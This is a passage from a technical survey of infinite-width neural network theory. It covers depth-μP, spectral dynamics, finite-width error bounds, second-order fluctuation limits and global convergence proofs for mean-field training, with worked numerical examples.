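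Their theorem makes only weak assumptions about the network. The activation function needs a second derivative that grows at most polynomially, which allows unbounded functions but excludes ReLU because of its kink. Unlike Nguyen and Pham, who give an explicit rate of convergence in the width for the mean-field ODEs, they do not give one.

Bordelon and Pehlevan say that their derivation is not entirely rigorous. They write the average over initial weights as an integral over all possible kernels, weighted by a factor $\exp(nS)$, where $S$ depends on the kernels. At large $n$ only the kernels at which $S$ is stationary matter, and the stationarity conditions are the equations above. At $\gamma_0=1$, the discrete-time version of the result agrees with the process that Yang and Hu obtain rigorously, so the main doubt is about extensions of the method rather than the basic equations.

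### Very deep residual networks

μP controls the effect of width when the depth is fixed, as *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) notes. For residual networks with many blocks, depth-μP adds a factor that depends on the number of blocks $R$. Yao and colleagues study the version

$$h_l=h_{l-1}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{Rn}}\,W_l\,\varphi(h_{l-1}),\qquad \hat y=\frac1n\,v\cdot h_R,$$

where $h_l$ is the state after block $l$, a list of $n$ numbers, and all initial weights have variance 1. The learning rate is proportional to $n$. The argument for the factor $1/\sqrt R$ is the same as the one for the width. Each block adds a random change of size $1/\sqrt R$, and $R$ such changes with random signs add up to order one. Each block also adds a learned change of size $1/R$, and these point in similar directions, so they add up to order one too.

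In the limit, each coordinate of the state at initialization follows a random path through the depth, driven by Brownian motion, and the backward signal follows another path driven by independent noise. Yao and colleagues prove that the squared Wasserstein distance between a coordinate's distribution and its limit is at most a constant times $1/n+1/R$.

They argue that during training the echoes persist at infinite width but shrink with depth. They estimate that an echo contributes only $1/R^2$ per block, compared with $1/R$ for the learned change. They therefore treat the backward weights as independent of the forward weights in their limiting equations, and they prove convergence to these equations under nondegeneracy assumptions.

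A linear network casts doubt on this. Let $\varphi(h)=h$, take one input with an initial state of mean square 1, and for one step update only the input weights. If $M$ is the product of the matrices $I+W_l/\sqrt{Rn}$, the step adds a multiple $c\,M^\top v$ to the initial state, and the output changes by

$$\frac{c}{n}\,v^\top MM^\top v\approx c\,\Big(1+\frac1R\Big)^R.$$

This is $2.70\,c$ for 100 blocks and approaches $2.72\,c$ as the number of blocks grows. With an independent copy of the blocks in the backward pass, the change would be only $c$ at any depth. Each block's echo is thus of order $1/R$, but their sum doesn't vanish.

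The example may fall outside the theorem's assumptions. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments with networks of width 128, the loss curves with and without reused weights nearly coincide under depth-μP, but the logarithmic scales make a moderate difference in training speed hard to see. Yao and colleagues mention that the earlier DMFT for infinite depth includes response functions, and the linear example suggests that it needs them.

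### Singular values and learning rates that transfer

Under μP, training changes each entry of a middle weight matrix very little. At width 10,000, the initial entries are about 0.01 and the changes about 0.0001. The changes still matter because they form a few coordinated patterns, and their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, are of order one. The singular values of the random initial matrix are of the same order, spread between 0 and 2.

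Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, calculate how the two parts combine. Most singular values stay where they were, and a few separate from the rest once the learned signal is strong enough. Classical random matrix results predict this separation when the signal is independent of the noise. Here the learned signal depends on the same random matrix through training, so the criterion for separation needs both the correlation and the response functions of DMFT.

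The largest stable learning rate depends on the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, so a learning rate can transfer from a small network to a large one only if that eigenvalue grows in the same way at both widths. Lauditi and colleagues find that it does under μP in deep linear networks. With the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling of the kernel limit, the eigenvalue's growth depends strongly on the width.

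Their infinite-width theory assumes a fixed number of steps and a fixed batch size, and they call it overly optimistic when the amount of data is large compared with the size of the model. Huang and Deng name the effects of finite width and finite data as the key frontier. The picture of a few separate singular values also fails for tasks with very many outputs, such as classifying ImageNet photographs or predicting the next word. Training on these tasks reshapes the whole range of singular values. Lauditi and colleagues reproduce this effect in a linear model whose number of outputs grows with its width.

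## How closely a finite network follows the limit

The limits described so far are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and most of them only for infinitely small steps. For fully connected networks with the mean-field scaling, theorems bound the error that a finite width $n$ and step size $\varepsilon$ cause. The bounds shrink at plausible rates, roughly $1/\sqrt n$ in the width and $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the step size, but their constants are so large that the bounds give no useful numerical guarantee for any network that anyone could train.

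### From SGD to the particle ODEs to the limit

Araújo et al. and Nguyen and Pham both bound the error in two stages. The first gives an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ between SGD and the particle ODEs of the same network over a fixed training time. The second adds the finite-width error between the particle ODEs and the limit.

To compare the particle ODEs with the limit, the proofs again give each weight an imaginary twin that moves as the limiting equations prescribe. Let $\bar w_i(k,j)$ be the twin of the weight $w_i(k,j)$, and let $H_i(j)$ be the pre-activation that the limit assigns to neuron $j$, an average over infinitely many lower neurons. If the lower layer has $n$ neurons, the error in the pre-activation is

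$$h_i(j)-H_i(j)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\Big[w_i(k,j)\,\varphi(h_{i-1}(k))-\bar w_i(k,j)\,\varphi(H_{i-1}(k))\Big]+\Big[\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\bar w_i(k,j)\,\varphi(H_{i-1}(k))-H_i(j)\Big].$$

The last bracket is the error from replacing an infinite average with $n$ random draws. It is of order $1/\sqrt n$ even if every weight equals its twin. The sum before it contains the errors from weights that differ from their twins and from lower neurons whose outputs are already wrong.

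Each layer inherits errors from the one before, so errors can grow with depth. Suppose that each layer multiplies the errors it receives by a factor $C$ and adds a fresh error of 0.01. For $C=1$, the errors in four successive layers are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. For $C=2$, they are 0.01, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.15. Backpropagation compounds the errors again as it moves back through the layers. In the proof by Araújo and colleagues, the error in a weight's velocity can reach a multiple of $C^{2L}$ times the typical distance between weights and their twins, where $C>1$ now bounds the labels, the network's functions and their derivatives.

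### How small errors grow during training

Let $D(t)$ be the average distance between the weights and their twins. Fresh errors increase it at a rate of at most $r$. The distance that already exists makes the velocities wrong by at most $A\,D(t)$, where $A$ is the Lipschitz constant of the velocities. Together,

$$D(t)\le rt+A\int_0^tD(s)\,ds.$$

The largest $D$ that satisfies this grows at exactly the rate $r+A\,D(t)$, starting from zero. Solving that equation gives Grönwall's inequality for this case:

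$$D(t)\le\frac rA\big(e^{At}-1\big).$$

The table uses $r=0.01$. Its last row is for feedback that pulls the weights back towards their twins, so that the distance grows at the rate $r-D(t)$.

| Feedback | $t=1$ | $t=5$ | $t=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes away, $A=1$ | 0.017 | 1.5 | 220 |
| Pushes away, $A=2$ | 0.032 | 110 | 2,400,000 |
| Pulls back at rate 1 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Grönwall's inequality gives a worst-case bound because a Lipschitz constant measures only the size of the feedback, not its direction. With the linear neurons of the first section and $s=1$, for example, the error in the network's output shrinks like $e^{-t}$, but the inequality allows it to grow like $e^{t}$. At $t=10$, these exponentials differ by a factor of about 500 million.

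This exponential growth can occur in training, though. In the earlier example, small deviations of a weight from an unstable balance point grow at exactly this rate, so any bound without the exponential needs further assumptions about the training problem.

### The bound with independent initial weights

Araújo and colleagues prove that after $k\le T/\varepsilon$ steps, the expected difference between the population loss of the actual network and that of the limit is at most

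$$C'\Big(\sqrt{\frac dN}+\varepsilon+\sqrt{\varepsilon d}\Big).$$

Here $N$ is the width of every hidden layer, and $d$ is the largest number of values a single neuron outputs. The constant $C'$ depends on $C$, the training time $T$ and the depth. The term $\sqrt{d/N}$ comes from the finite number of neurons, $\varepsilon$ from the discrete steps, and $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$ from the random examples. The same expression, with a different constant, bounds the expected distance between the weights on any single path and their twins.

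Without the constant, and with $d=10$, the bound gives:

| Width $N$ | Step size $\varepsilon$ | Width term | Sampling term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.132 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The width and sampling terms are equal when $\varepsilon=1/N$. At width 1,000, making the step size 100 times smaller lowers their total by only about a fifth, but training then takes 100 times as many steps. Reducing the width term tenfold requires 100 times as many neurons per layer, and therefore 10,000 times as many weights between the hidden layers.

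The theorem's $d$ also includes the input dimension, which is 784 for MNIST images. That would make the width term 0.89 at $N=1{,}000$. But the lemmas in the proof that bound the distance between the weights and their twins use only the dimensions of hidden neurons. These are 1 in an ordinary network, which would make the term 0.03. The larger figure therefore seems to come from how the theorem defines $d$, not from a real effect of the input's size.

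The constant is the main obstacle to using the bound. If tanh neurons have weights between −2 and 2, we can take $C=2$. The labels and the output are then at most 2 in size, so the loss can never exceed 8, and the total of 0.132 in the table's first row is informative only if $C'$ is below about 60. But the proof's constant contains a factor of the form

$$e^{\,C^{2L+1}\,T},$$

even if we leave out further numerical factors in the exponent. For $L=4$ and $T=1$ the exponent is 512, which makes the factor about $10^{222}$. One more hidden layer raises the exponent to 2,048.

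The theorem gives the rate at which the error vanishes, but not its size at any given width. Constants measured in experiments can be far smaller than the theorem's, as they were for Chizat's small residual network.

### The bound for general initial weights

The bound of Nguyen and Pham also covers correlated initial weights and trained outer layers. It concerns $\mathcal D_T$, the root mean square of the weights' largest distances from their twins up to time $T$, in the layer where this is greatest. For any $\delta>0$, they prove that

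$$\mathcal D_T\le K\big(n_{\min}^{-c_1}+\varepsilon^{c_1}\big)\sqrt{\log\Big(\frac{n_{\max}^2}{\delta}+e\Big)}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta-KL\,n_{\max}\exp(-K\,n_{\min}^{c_2})$. The narrowest and widest hidden layers have $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ neurons, and $e$ is Euler's number. The exponent $c_1$ lies somewhere between 0 and $\tfrac12$, and $c_2$ between 0 and $\tfrac1{52}$. The letter $K$ stands for constants that may differ from place to place.

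The width of the narrowest layer matters most, because the widest layer enters the bound only through a logarithm. With $\delta=0.01$, the square root in the bound is 4.3 if the widest layer has 1,000 neurons and 5.3 if it has 100,000. When all hidden layers have widths proportional to $n$, it's enough for the step size to be small compared with $1/\log n$. The step size therefore hardly has to shrink as the network gets wider, since $1/\log n$ only falls from about 0.11 to 0.07 as $n$ grows from 10,000 to a million.

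The training time doesn't appear in the formula because the theorem holds only if $n_{\min}$ exceeds some threshold $n^*$ and $\varepsilon$ is below some threshold $\varepsilon^*$, both of which depend on $T$ and $L$. The proof shows where the time dependence went. If no initial weight or bias above the first layer exceeds $B$ in size, the distance between the particle ODEs and the limit is at most about

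$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n_{\max}}{n_{\min}}}\;e^{K_T(1+B)},\qquad K_T=K^{\bar K}\big(1+T^{\bar K}\big),$$

where $\bar K$ can be as large as $K^L$. The size of the weights is in the exponent because a neuron multiplies the errors of its inputs by its weights.

Gaussian weights have no fixed bound $B$. Among a million standard Gaussian draws, the largest is typically around 5, and among a trillion it is around 7. Nguyen and Pham therefore cut off the initial weights at a multiple of $\sqrt{\log n_{\min}}$ and show that this changes the trajectories very little. The exponential then becomes roughly $e^{K_T\sqrt{\log n}}$, which grows more slowly than any power of $n$. We can absorb it by lowering the exponent of the rate from $\tfrac12$ to $c_1$, provided that

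$$\log n\ge\Big(\frac{K_T}{\tfrac12-c_1}\Big)^2.$$

Even if $K_T$ were only 2, a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ would require $\log n\ge64$, or about $6\times10^{27}$ neurons per layer.

The probability in the theorem has a similar problem. If we set every unspecified constant to 1 and $c_2$ to its upper limit, $n\exp(-n^{1/52})$ stays above 1 until the width reaches about $10^{128}$, so at any smaller width the theorem doesn't guarantee a positive probability. The exponent $\tfrac1{52}$ comes from a lemma about the fiftieth moments of the initial weights, which suggests that a more careful proof could give a much better bound. Nguyen and Pham say that they did not work out explicit values for $c_1$ and $c_2$ because of how these depend on other hidden constants. An earlier version of their paper proves the rate with $c_1=\tfrac12$ for initial weights that are bounded in all layers except the first.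 That result bounds the largest error of any weight, rather than the root mean square error.

Small errors in the weights also lead to small errors in what the network computes. A corollary gives the same rate for data averages of any bounded Lipschitz function of a layer's pre-activations, and of suitable functions of the label and the output.

### Longer training times

Grönwall's inequality limits the training time for which these bounds are useful. A bound of $e^{At}/\sqrt n$ stays below 1 only until $t=\log n/(2A)$. With $A=1$, that time is 6.9 for a million neurons and 13.8 for a trillion, so squaring the width only doubles it. Many learning problems take much longer, because neurons with random initial weights start out nearly unrelated to the pattern in the data and move slowly at first.

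Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) get past this restriction for one hidden layer in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*. They replace the single worst-case constant $A$ with a differential equation that tracks how each neuron's velocity responds to a change in its own position. For targets that depend on the input only through its component in one unknown direction, this response is at most a constant times the neuron's velocity, so a neuron amplifies errors strongly only while it is moving fast. The number of neurons they need then grows polynomially with the input dimension, even when the training time does too. With Grönwall's inequality, the number would grow exponentially with the training time.

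The 2026 uniform-in-time paper, also about one hidden layer, concerns bounds that don't get worse with training time. Neither result covers deeper networks, where a neuron's velocity also depends on how the layers around it have changed.

### Calculating the error instead of bounding it

For wide networks one can also calculate the error to leading order. The central limit theorem suggests deviations from the limit of order $1/\sqrt n$. Pham and Nguyen, who introduced the neuronal embedding, derive equations for these deviations at any depth in *Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks* (2021). They consider networks whose hidden layers all have width $n$, and replace SGD with the particle ODEs, so the only randomness is in the initial weights. The activation functions must be smooth and bounded. The loss doesn't have to be convex, but its derivatives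 must be bounded, as they are for a smoothed Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors.

Their calculation splits the deviation into a sampling error and the network's response to it. The output of a network built entirely from twins would still differ from the limit, because its $n$ neurons per layer are only a random sample. Let $G(t,x)$ be this difference multiplied by $\sqrt n$. The sampling error also moves the real weights away from their twins. Let $R_i$ be the distance of a weight in layer $i$ from its twin, also multiplied by $\sqrt n$.

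With the linear neurons of the first section, we can solve for both. Let $g$ be $\sqrt n$ times the difference between the average initial weight of the $n$ neurons and the mean of the distribution they come from. All the twins shift by the same amount, so their average stays wrong by $g/\sqrt n$ forever, and $G=gx$. The real neurons feel this error and the effect of their own reaction to it:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=-s\,(g+R),\qquad R(0)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(t)=-g\,\big(1-e^{-st}\big).$$

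The total output error is $(G+Rx)/\sqrt n=g\,e^{-st}x/\sqrt n$. It decays to zero during training, even though every neuron ends up $|g|/\sqrt n$ away from its twin. With 10,000 neurons and initial weights of variance 1, this distance is typically 0.01. A bound on the distance between neurons and their twins can therefore overstate the error in the network's output.

### The size of the sampling error

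Pham and Nguyen prove that $G$ and the corresponding errors in the gradients become Gaussian with mean zero as the width grows. The convergence rate they prove for the moments of averages of these quantities is only $n^{-1/8}$, which is 0.32 at $n=10{,}000$.

The variance of $G$ has a simple form. Let $z_i(c_i)$ be the derivative of the network's output with respect to the output of neuron $c_i$, rescaled to order one. The neurons of different layers are independent samples, so each hidden layer contributes its own term:

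$$\mathrm{Var}\,G(t,x)=\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\mathrm{Var}_{C_i}\Big[\varphi\big(H_i(t,x,C_i)\big)\,z_i(C_i)\Big].$$

In network A from the earlier sections, all the lower neurons output 1 and have the same $z_1=1.5$, so the lower layer contributes nothing to the error. The upper neurons output 3 or 0 with equal probability, so their outputs have variance 2.25. With 100 neurons per layer, the typical output error is $\sqrt{2.25/100}=0.15$, as we found before.

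Network B has the same weights in a different arrangement. All its neurons output 1, and the formula gives a variance of zero. With 100 lower neurons, each upper pre-activation is still typically wrong by 0.2, but these errors almost cancel when we average over the upper layer, because the upper neurons all receive input from the same lower neurons. If the lower layer happens to contain too many neurons with label 1, the upper neurons with label 1 come out too high, and those with label 2 come out too low by the same amount. The remaining output error is typically 0.02 with 100 neurons per layer and 0.0002 with 10,000, so it shrinks like $1/n$.

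The main text of the paper has a different formula, a recursion that averages the variances of the lower neurons' pre-activations, multiplied by squared weights and slopes. It ignores that errors of different neurons can cancel, so in general it gives only an upper bound. For network B with 100 neurons per layer, it predicts an output error of 0.2, which is ten times too large. This looks like a slip in the formula, since the correct version needs the covariances between neurons.

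### How the deviations spread through the layers

In a deep network, one sampling error affects the weights of every layer. In the earlier finite copy of network A, 54 of the 100 upper neurons happened to have label 1, which made the output error 0.12. For the upper neurons with label 1, the last-layer weights start to fall at a rate of 0.36 and the incoming weights at a rate of 0.12. The input weights of all the lower neurons fall at a rate of 0.19. The deviations in the three layers are correlated because they have the same cause.

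The general equation for $R_i$ contains these effects. For squared error, let $D_i$ be the derivative of the limiting network's output with respect to a weight in layer $i$, rescaled to order one, and let $D_{ri}$ be the corresponding second derivative for weights in layers $r$ and $i$. Then

$$\partial_tR_i=-\,\mathbb E\Big[D_i\Big(G+\sum_{r=1}^L\mathbb E_C[R_rD_r]\Big)\Big]-\mathbb E\Big[(\hat y-y)\Big(G_i+\sum_{r=1}^L\mathbb E_C[R_rD_{ri}]\Big)\Big],$$

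where $G_i$ is the sampling error in the derivative $D_i$, multiplied by $\sqrt n$. In the first expectation, the weight responds to the total output error, which consists of the sampling error and the deviations of all the weights. In the second, it responds to errors in the gradient. That part vanishes once the limit fits the data perfectly, because $\hat y-y$ is then zero.

Pham and Nguyen call this system the second-order mean-field limit. They prove that it has a unique solution, which depends linearly on the sampling errors. For the actual sampling errors of a finite network, the mean squared difference between the network's scaled deviations and $R_i$ is at most a constant divided by $n$, where the constant again depends on the training time. A trained weight is therefore its twin plus $R_i/\sqrt n$, with a remainder of order $1/n$. At width 10,000, ignoring constants, the correction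 is about 0.01 and the remainder about 0.0001.

### Output errors that training removes

The weights of the finite copy of network A move, although those of the infinite network stay still, and this movement removes the error. To leading order, the gradients of the three layers reduce the error at a rate of 4.5 + 0.5 + 2.25 = 7.25 times its size. By $t=0.5$, the error has shrunk from 0.12 to a few thousandths.

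Pham and Nguyen show that if the limit starts at a global minimum of the loss, or converges to one fast enough, gradient descent gradually eliminates the variance of the network's output, even when that variance is multiplied by $n$. Earlier work had found this for networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error on a finite training set. The new result covers deeper networks, nonconvex losses and data distributions with infinitely many possible examples.

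The conditions limit how much this tells us about real training. They rule out a penalty on the weights and leave out the noise from random examples. If the labels are noisy, SGD at a fixed step size would bring some of the variance back, since single examples then move the weights even at the minimum. For deep networks, nobody has proved a general convergence rate, although Pham and Nguyen argue from Nguyen's experiments that the rate is unlikely to be terrible.

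### Comparing real networks of different widths

Experiments avoid the problem of unknown constants. Nguyen trained four-layer networks on MNIST with widths from 100 to 1,600, using the layerwise learning rates. As width increased, it had less and less effect on training behaviour, as the mean-field limit predicts.

Agreement between networks of different widths doesn't test the limiting equations, though, just as the MNIST histograms didn't for one hidden layer. Even the seven-layer networks of Hajjar and colleagues, whose loss didn't change, would match wider networks that learn nothing.

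Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales*. Their networks use a scaling under which features keep changing at large width, so the results bear more on limits like that of μP than on the mean-field ODEs. Vyas and colleagues compared loss curves and also predictions on individual test examples, which is a stricter test because two networks can have the same loss and make different mistakes. When trained on fresh examples, wide networks agreed closely on both measures early in training. On CIFAR-5m, a set of several million synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10, they agreed throughout training at widths used in practice. The distributions of pre-activations and the effects of large learning rates also matched across widths.

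On harder tasks, such as ImageNet and language modelling, the networks diverged systematically as training went on. Vyas and colleagues trace this to two effects. First, the output varies between random initializations, with a variance proportional to $1/n$, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes this variation. Second, narrow networks have a systematic error that averaging can't remove, since an average over many of them still performs worse than a single wide network.

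The second-order limit helps explain this pattern, although it describes a different scaling. Its deviations of order $1/\sqrt n$ depend linearly on Gaussian errors with mean zero, so they cancel when we average over initializations. A systematic shift can appear only in the remainder of order $1/n$. If we average 100 networks of width 1,000, the typical random error falls from about 0.03 to 0.003, ignoring constants, while a shift of 0.001 does not change. Early in training, the shift is much smaller than the random error. But the constant in the shift can grow with training time, which may be why the systematic error matters most late in training and on hard tasks.

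## Whether the limiting dynamics reach the lowest loss

Along the limiting flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the mean squared velocity of the weights. The loss can't fall below zero, so it must level off, but not necessarily at its lowest possible value. A population of ReLU neurons that all output zero never moves, and a four-layer network with independent mean-zero weights can also start at a stationary point. Most theorems on this question assume that the weights converge as training continues, then prove that they can only converge to a global minimum.

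### One hidden layer

Chizat and Bach proved such a theorem for $L=2$. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, explain the mechanism and extend it. For a neuron with input weights $w$ and last-layer weight $a$, the first variation of the loss is

$$V(a,w)=a\,g(w),\qquad g(w)=\mathbb E\big[(\hat y(x)-y)\,\varphi(w\cdot x)\big].$$

Each neuron moves down the gradient of $V$, so $da/dt=-g(w)$, and therefore

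$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{a^2}{2}=-a\,g(w)=-V.$$

Suppose the flow converges to a population that doesn't minimize the loss. Because the loss is convex under mixing, adding some kind of neuron would lower it, so $V$ is negative somewhere. Petit and colleagues construct an "escape region" of neurons for which $V$ stays below some negative number $-\eta$ from then on. For these neurons, $a^2$ grows by at least $2\eta$ per unit of time. Even if they make up a tiny share of the population, the population's mean squared weight grows without bound, which contradicts convergence in the Wasserstein distance.

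The argument requires some neurons to be in the escape region when the flow gets close to its supposed limit. This is guaranteed if the initial weights cover all possible values, because the flow moves neurons continuously and so can't leave a gap in the values they cover. In the example of the stuck ReLU population, a few neurons with $w=1$ would be enough, since their last-layer weights would start to grow at rate 1.

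Earlier theorems covered ReLU, whose output doubles when its input doubles, and bounded activation functions with a single output. Petit and colleagues extend these results to GELU, SiLU and a single attention layer, but still assume that the flow converges.

With two or more hidden layers, the loss is no longer convex under mixing, so the proof needs another way to show that a stationary point is a minimum.

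### A theorem for three layers

Pham and Nguyen (2021), in *Global Convergence of Three-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime*, prove global convergence for $L=3$ with independent initial weights. Let $\ell(y,\hat y)$ be the loss on one example and $\ell'$ its derivative with respect to the prediction, which is $\hat y-y$ for squared error. Apart from technical bounds, they assume the following:

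- The hidden layers have bounded, smooth activation functions, and the upper one has a nonzero slope everywhere, as tanh does.
- The initial input weights cover the whole space, so every ball contains a positive share of the neurons. Gaussian weights satisfy this.
- Weighted sums of first-layer neurons $\varphi(u\cdot x)$, with any input weights $u$, can approximate every square-integrable function of the input. This property is called universal approximation.
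- The weights converge, on average over the neurons, as $t\to\infty$. In addition, the velocities of the weights between the hidden layers go to zero uniformly over the lower neurons.
- If the last layer is trained, the initial loss is lower than that of a network that always outputs zero.

If $\ell$ is convex in the prediction, the loss then converges to the lowest value that any function of the input can achieve, whether or not a network computes that function. For example, if the label is 0 or 2 with equal probability for every input, half the squared error converges to 0.5.

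The loss converges to zero even when $\ell$ is not convex, provided the input determines the label and $\ell'$ is zero only where $\ell$ is zero. One example is $r^2/(1+r^2)$, where $r$ is the error. This function is not convex because it flattens out for large errors.

The argument still works for a three-layer network with the usual mean-zero weights, although the last assumption seems to exclude them because the limiting network then starts with output zero. The proof only needs the loss to drop below its value at output zero at some point, and the network starts to learn immediately from mean-zero weights unless outputting zero is already optimal.

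### From a stationary point to zero error

The proof looks at the weights between the two hidden layers.

1. The weight from lower neuron $c_1$ to upper neuron $c_2$ has velocity $-\mathbb E[\Delta_2(c_2)\,\varphi(w_1(t,c_1)\cdot x)]$. It is zero only if the upper neuron's error signal is orthogonal to the lower neuron's output, meaning that their product averages to zero over the data.
2. At every finite time, the lower neurons still cover all input weights $u$. Late in training all the velocities are tiny, so $\mathbb E[\Delta_2(c_2)\,\varphi(u\cdot x)]$ is tiny for every $u$.
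3. As $t\to\infty$, the error signal converges because the weights do. Its limit is exactly orthogonal to $\varphi(u\cdot x)$ for every $u$.
4. By universal approximation, only zero is orthogonal to all of these functions. The limiting error signal, averaged over the labels that can occur with an input, is therefore zero at almost every input.
5. The error signal is the product of $\ell'$, the slope of the upper neuron and its last-layer weight. The slope is never zero, and some last-layer weights are nonzero, because otherwise the network would output zero and have a higher loss than it does. So the average of $\ell'$ over the labels is zero at almost every input.

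Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, and an upper neuron has error signal 1 on one and −1 on the other. If a lower neuron has the same output on both inputs, the error signals cancel and its connection to the upper neuron doesn't change. If a lower neuron outputs 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, its connection falls at rate 0.5. The network can stop changing with these error signals only if no lower neuron distinguishes the two inputs.

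For squared error, the last step means that $\hat y(x)$ is the mean label at $x$, which is the best possible prediction. The proof needs convexity only when labels are random. For example, with the nonconvex loss $r^2/(1+r^2)$ and labels 0 and 10 equally likely, the two derivatives cancel at a prediction of 5. The expected loss there is 0.96, while a prediction near 0 has an expected loss of about 0.5.

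### Why the input weights stay spread out

The second step uses coverage at finite times because coverage may be lost in the limit. Suppose every input weight moves towards 2 at a speed equal to its distance from 2, capped at 1. At any finite time there are still neurons at every value, but after 10 units of time all those that started between 1 and 3 are within 0.00005 of 2, and in the limit every neuron is at 2. Pham and Nguyen point out that such concentration can be desirable when the network should learn a solution with only a few distinct kinds of neuron.

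They therefore prove only that coverage persists at every finite time. When the initial weights are independent, a lower neuron's path depends only on its initial input weights $u$. Its position at time $t$ is a continuous function of $u$ and lies within a bounded distance of $u$.

For a single input weight, this is enough. If no weight has moved by more than 5, the neuron that started at −2 is now at 3 or below, and the one that started at 8 is at 3 or above. By continuity, some neuron that started between them is now at 3. The same reasoning works for every other value.

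With several input weights, the argument is topological. Adding a point at infinity turns the space of weights into a sphere, and training continuously deforms the identity map on this sphere. The deformed map must reach every point, because otherwise the sphere could be shrunk continuously to a single point within itself, which is impossible.

### What the convergence assumption requires

The uniform condition on the velocities is stronger than convergence on average. If only one in a million lower neurons has the input weights to detect the remaining error, the average velocity could be tiny while the connections of these neurons are still changing quickly.

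Pham and Nguyen show that this condition is necessary. Suppose the last-layer weights converge on average, and the loss grows without bound when the prediction does. If the loss reaches its minimum, the velocities must vanish uniformly, because every one of them contains the factor $\ell'$. (For convex losses, the printed proof assumes that each individual label can be fitted exactly, which random labels make impossible. Averaging $\ell'$ over the labels first seems to repair this.)

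They don't show that the weights themselves have to converge, and assuming convergence is more restrictive than it looks. A network with the limiting weights computes a continuous function of the input, and by the theorem this function must equal the target almost everywhere. So if the target jumps, the assumptions can't all hold. An example is a label that is −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, with data arbitrarily close to zero on both sides. A neuron $\tanh(wx)$ fits the jump better as $w$ grows but never fits it exactly. The loss may still go to zero in such a case, but the weights don't converge, so the theorem doesn't apply.

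### Assuming a limit with a density

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos also prove a theorem for $L=3$, using their own limiting equations. They assume that the input determines the label and that the activation function is bounded, increasing and analytic (represented by a power series near every point), as the sigmoid is. If the joint distribution of a first-layer, a middle and a last-layer weight converges to a distribution with a density and finite first moments, the loss in the limit is zero.

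Their proof starts from the same orthogonality but obtains a rich enough family of functions differently. At the limit, the average product of an error signal and $\varphi(u\cdot x)$ is zero for all $u$ in some region that the lower neurons fill. Because this average is an analytic function of $u$, it must then be zero for every $u$. The neurons therefore need to fill only a small region, not the whole space.

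A density requires the neurons to stay spread out in the limit itself, which Pham and Nguyen avoid assuming. In the limiting equations, all the middle weights between two given neurons shift by the same amount, so they keep their initial spread. A density can therefore disappear only if the first- or last-layer weights concentrate. With the linear neurons of the first section, the distribution shifts without changing shape, so it keeps its density. In the example where all the input weights move towards 2, the density is lost, even if the final network fits the target perfectly. Assuming a density thus excludes some networks that train successfully.

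Convergence is itself a strong assumption. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos note that nobody has verified it in general for ordinary training without a penalty on the weights, even with one hidden layer. They suggest that a suitable penalty or added noise could guarantee convergence.

### Any depth: bidirectional diversity

The three-layer proof doesn't extend directly to deeper networks with independent weights. When $L=4$, all neurons in the second hidden layer compute the same function, so the layer above can't detect differences in error between inputs that this function maps to the same value. Pham and Nguyen (2020), in *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks*, prove a global convergence theorem for any depth by making the initial weights correlated.

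In the neuronal embedding, each neuron in a hidden layer has two functions, one giving its incoming weight from each neuron in the layer below and the other its outgoing weight to each neuron in the layer above. Their condition, bidirectional diversity, requires that for every pair of square-integrable functions, a positive share of the layer's neurons have incoming and outgoing functions close to that pair. In the first hidden layer, the incoming function is the list of input weights.

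Suppose the layer below has two types of neurons. An incoming function is then a pair of numbers, and the condition requires neurons with incoming functions close to every possible pair, such as (3, −1) and (−1, 3). With independent weights, every neuron has the same average incoming weights, so the condition fails for every $L\ge3$.

The first of the proof's three steps shows that diversity persists at every finite time. For any target pair of functions at time $T$, the equations for one neuron can be solved backwards in time to find a starting pair, because the paths of all the other neurons are given. Neurons that start close enough to this pair end up close to the target, and a positive share of neurons start there.

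This step is why diversity has to hold in both directions. A neuron's outgoing weights determine its error signal, which determines how its incoming weights move. A neuron may therefore have to start with a particular outgoing function to reach a given incoming function at time $T$.

The second step moves up through the layers. If the neurons in one layer have pre-activations close to every square-integrable function of the input, and the incoming weights of the next layer are diverse, then the next layer has this property too. The activation function must preserve the diversity, which any bounded, continuous, nonconstant function does.

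The third step uses the assumption that the velocities of the last-layer weights vanish uniformly. This makes $\ell'$ orthogonal to the outputs of the last hidden layer, which are rich enough to force the average of $\ell'$ to zero at almost every input. The conclusions are the same as for three layers, but the three-layer theorem isn't a special case of this one because it allows independent weights. This is possible because its proof uses the weights between the hidden layers and needs diversity only in the first layer.

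Fang and colleagues, who describe neurons by their features, prove that under suitable conditions the limiting dynamics of their residual network reach a global minimum if they converge. Skip connections carry the first layer's diversity to later layers. This diversity survives the changes those layers make because, as with the single input weight above, values that cover the whole line still cover it after continuous changes of bounded size.

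### Independent features under μP

μP prevents the collapse by using larger independent initial weights. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, study infinitely wide networks of any depth under μP, trained on a finite set of examples with steps of fixed size. They prove that in every hidden layer, the features of different training examples stay linearly independent at every step, even though the features change substantially.

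In one step with step size $\varepsilon$, the last-layer weight of a neuron changes by

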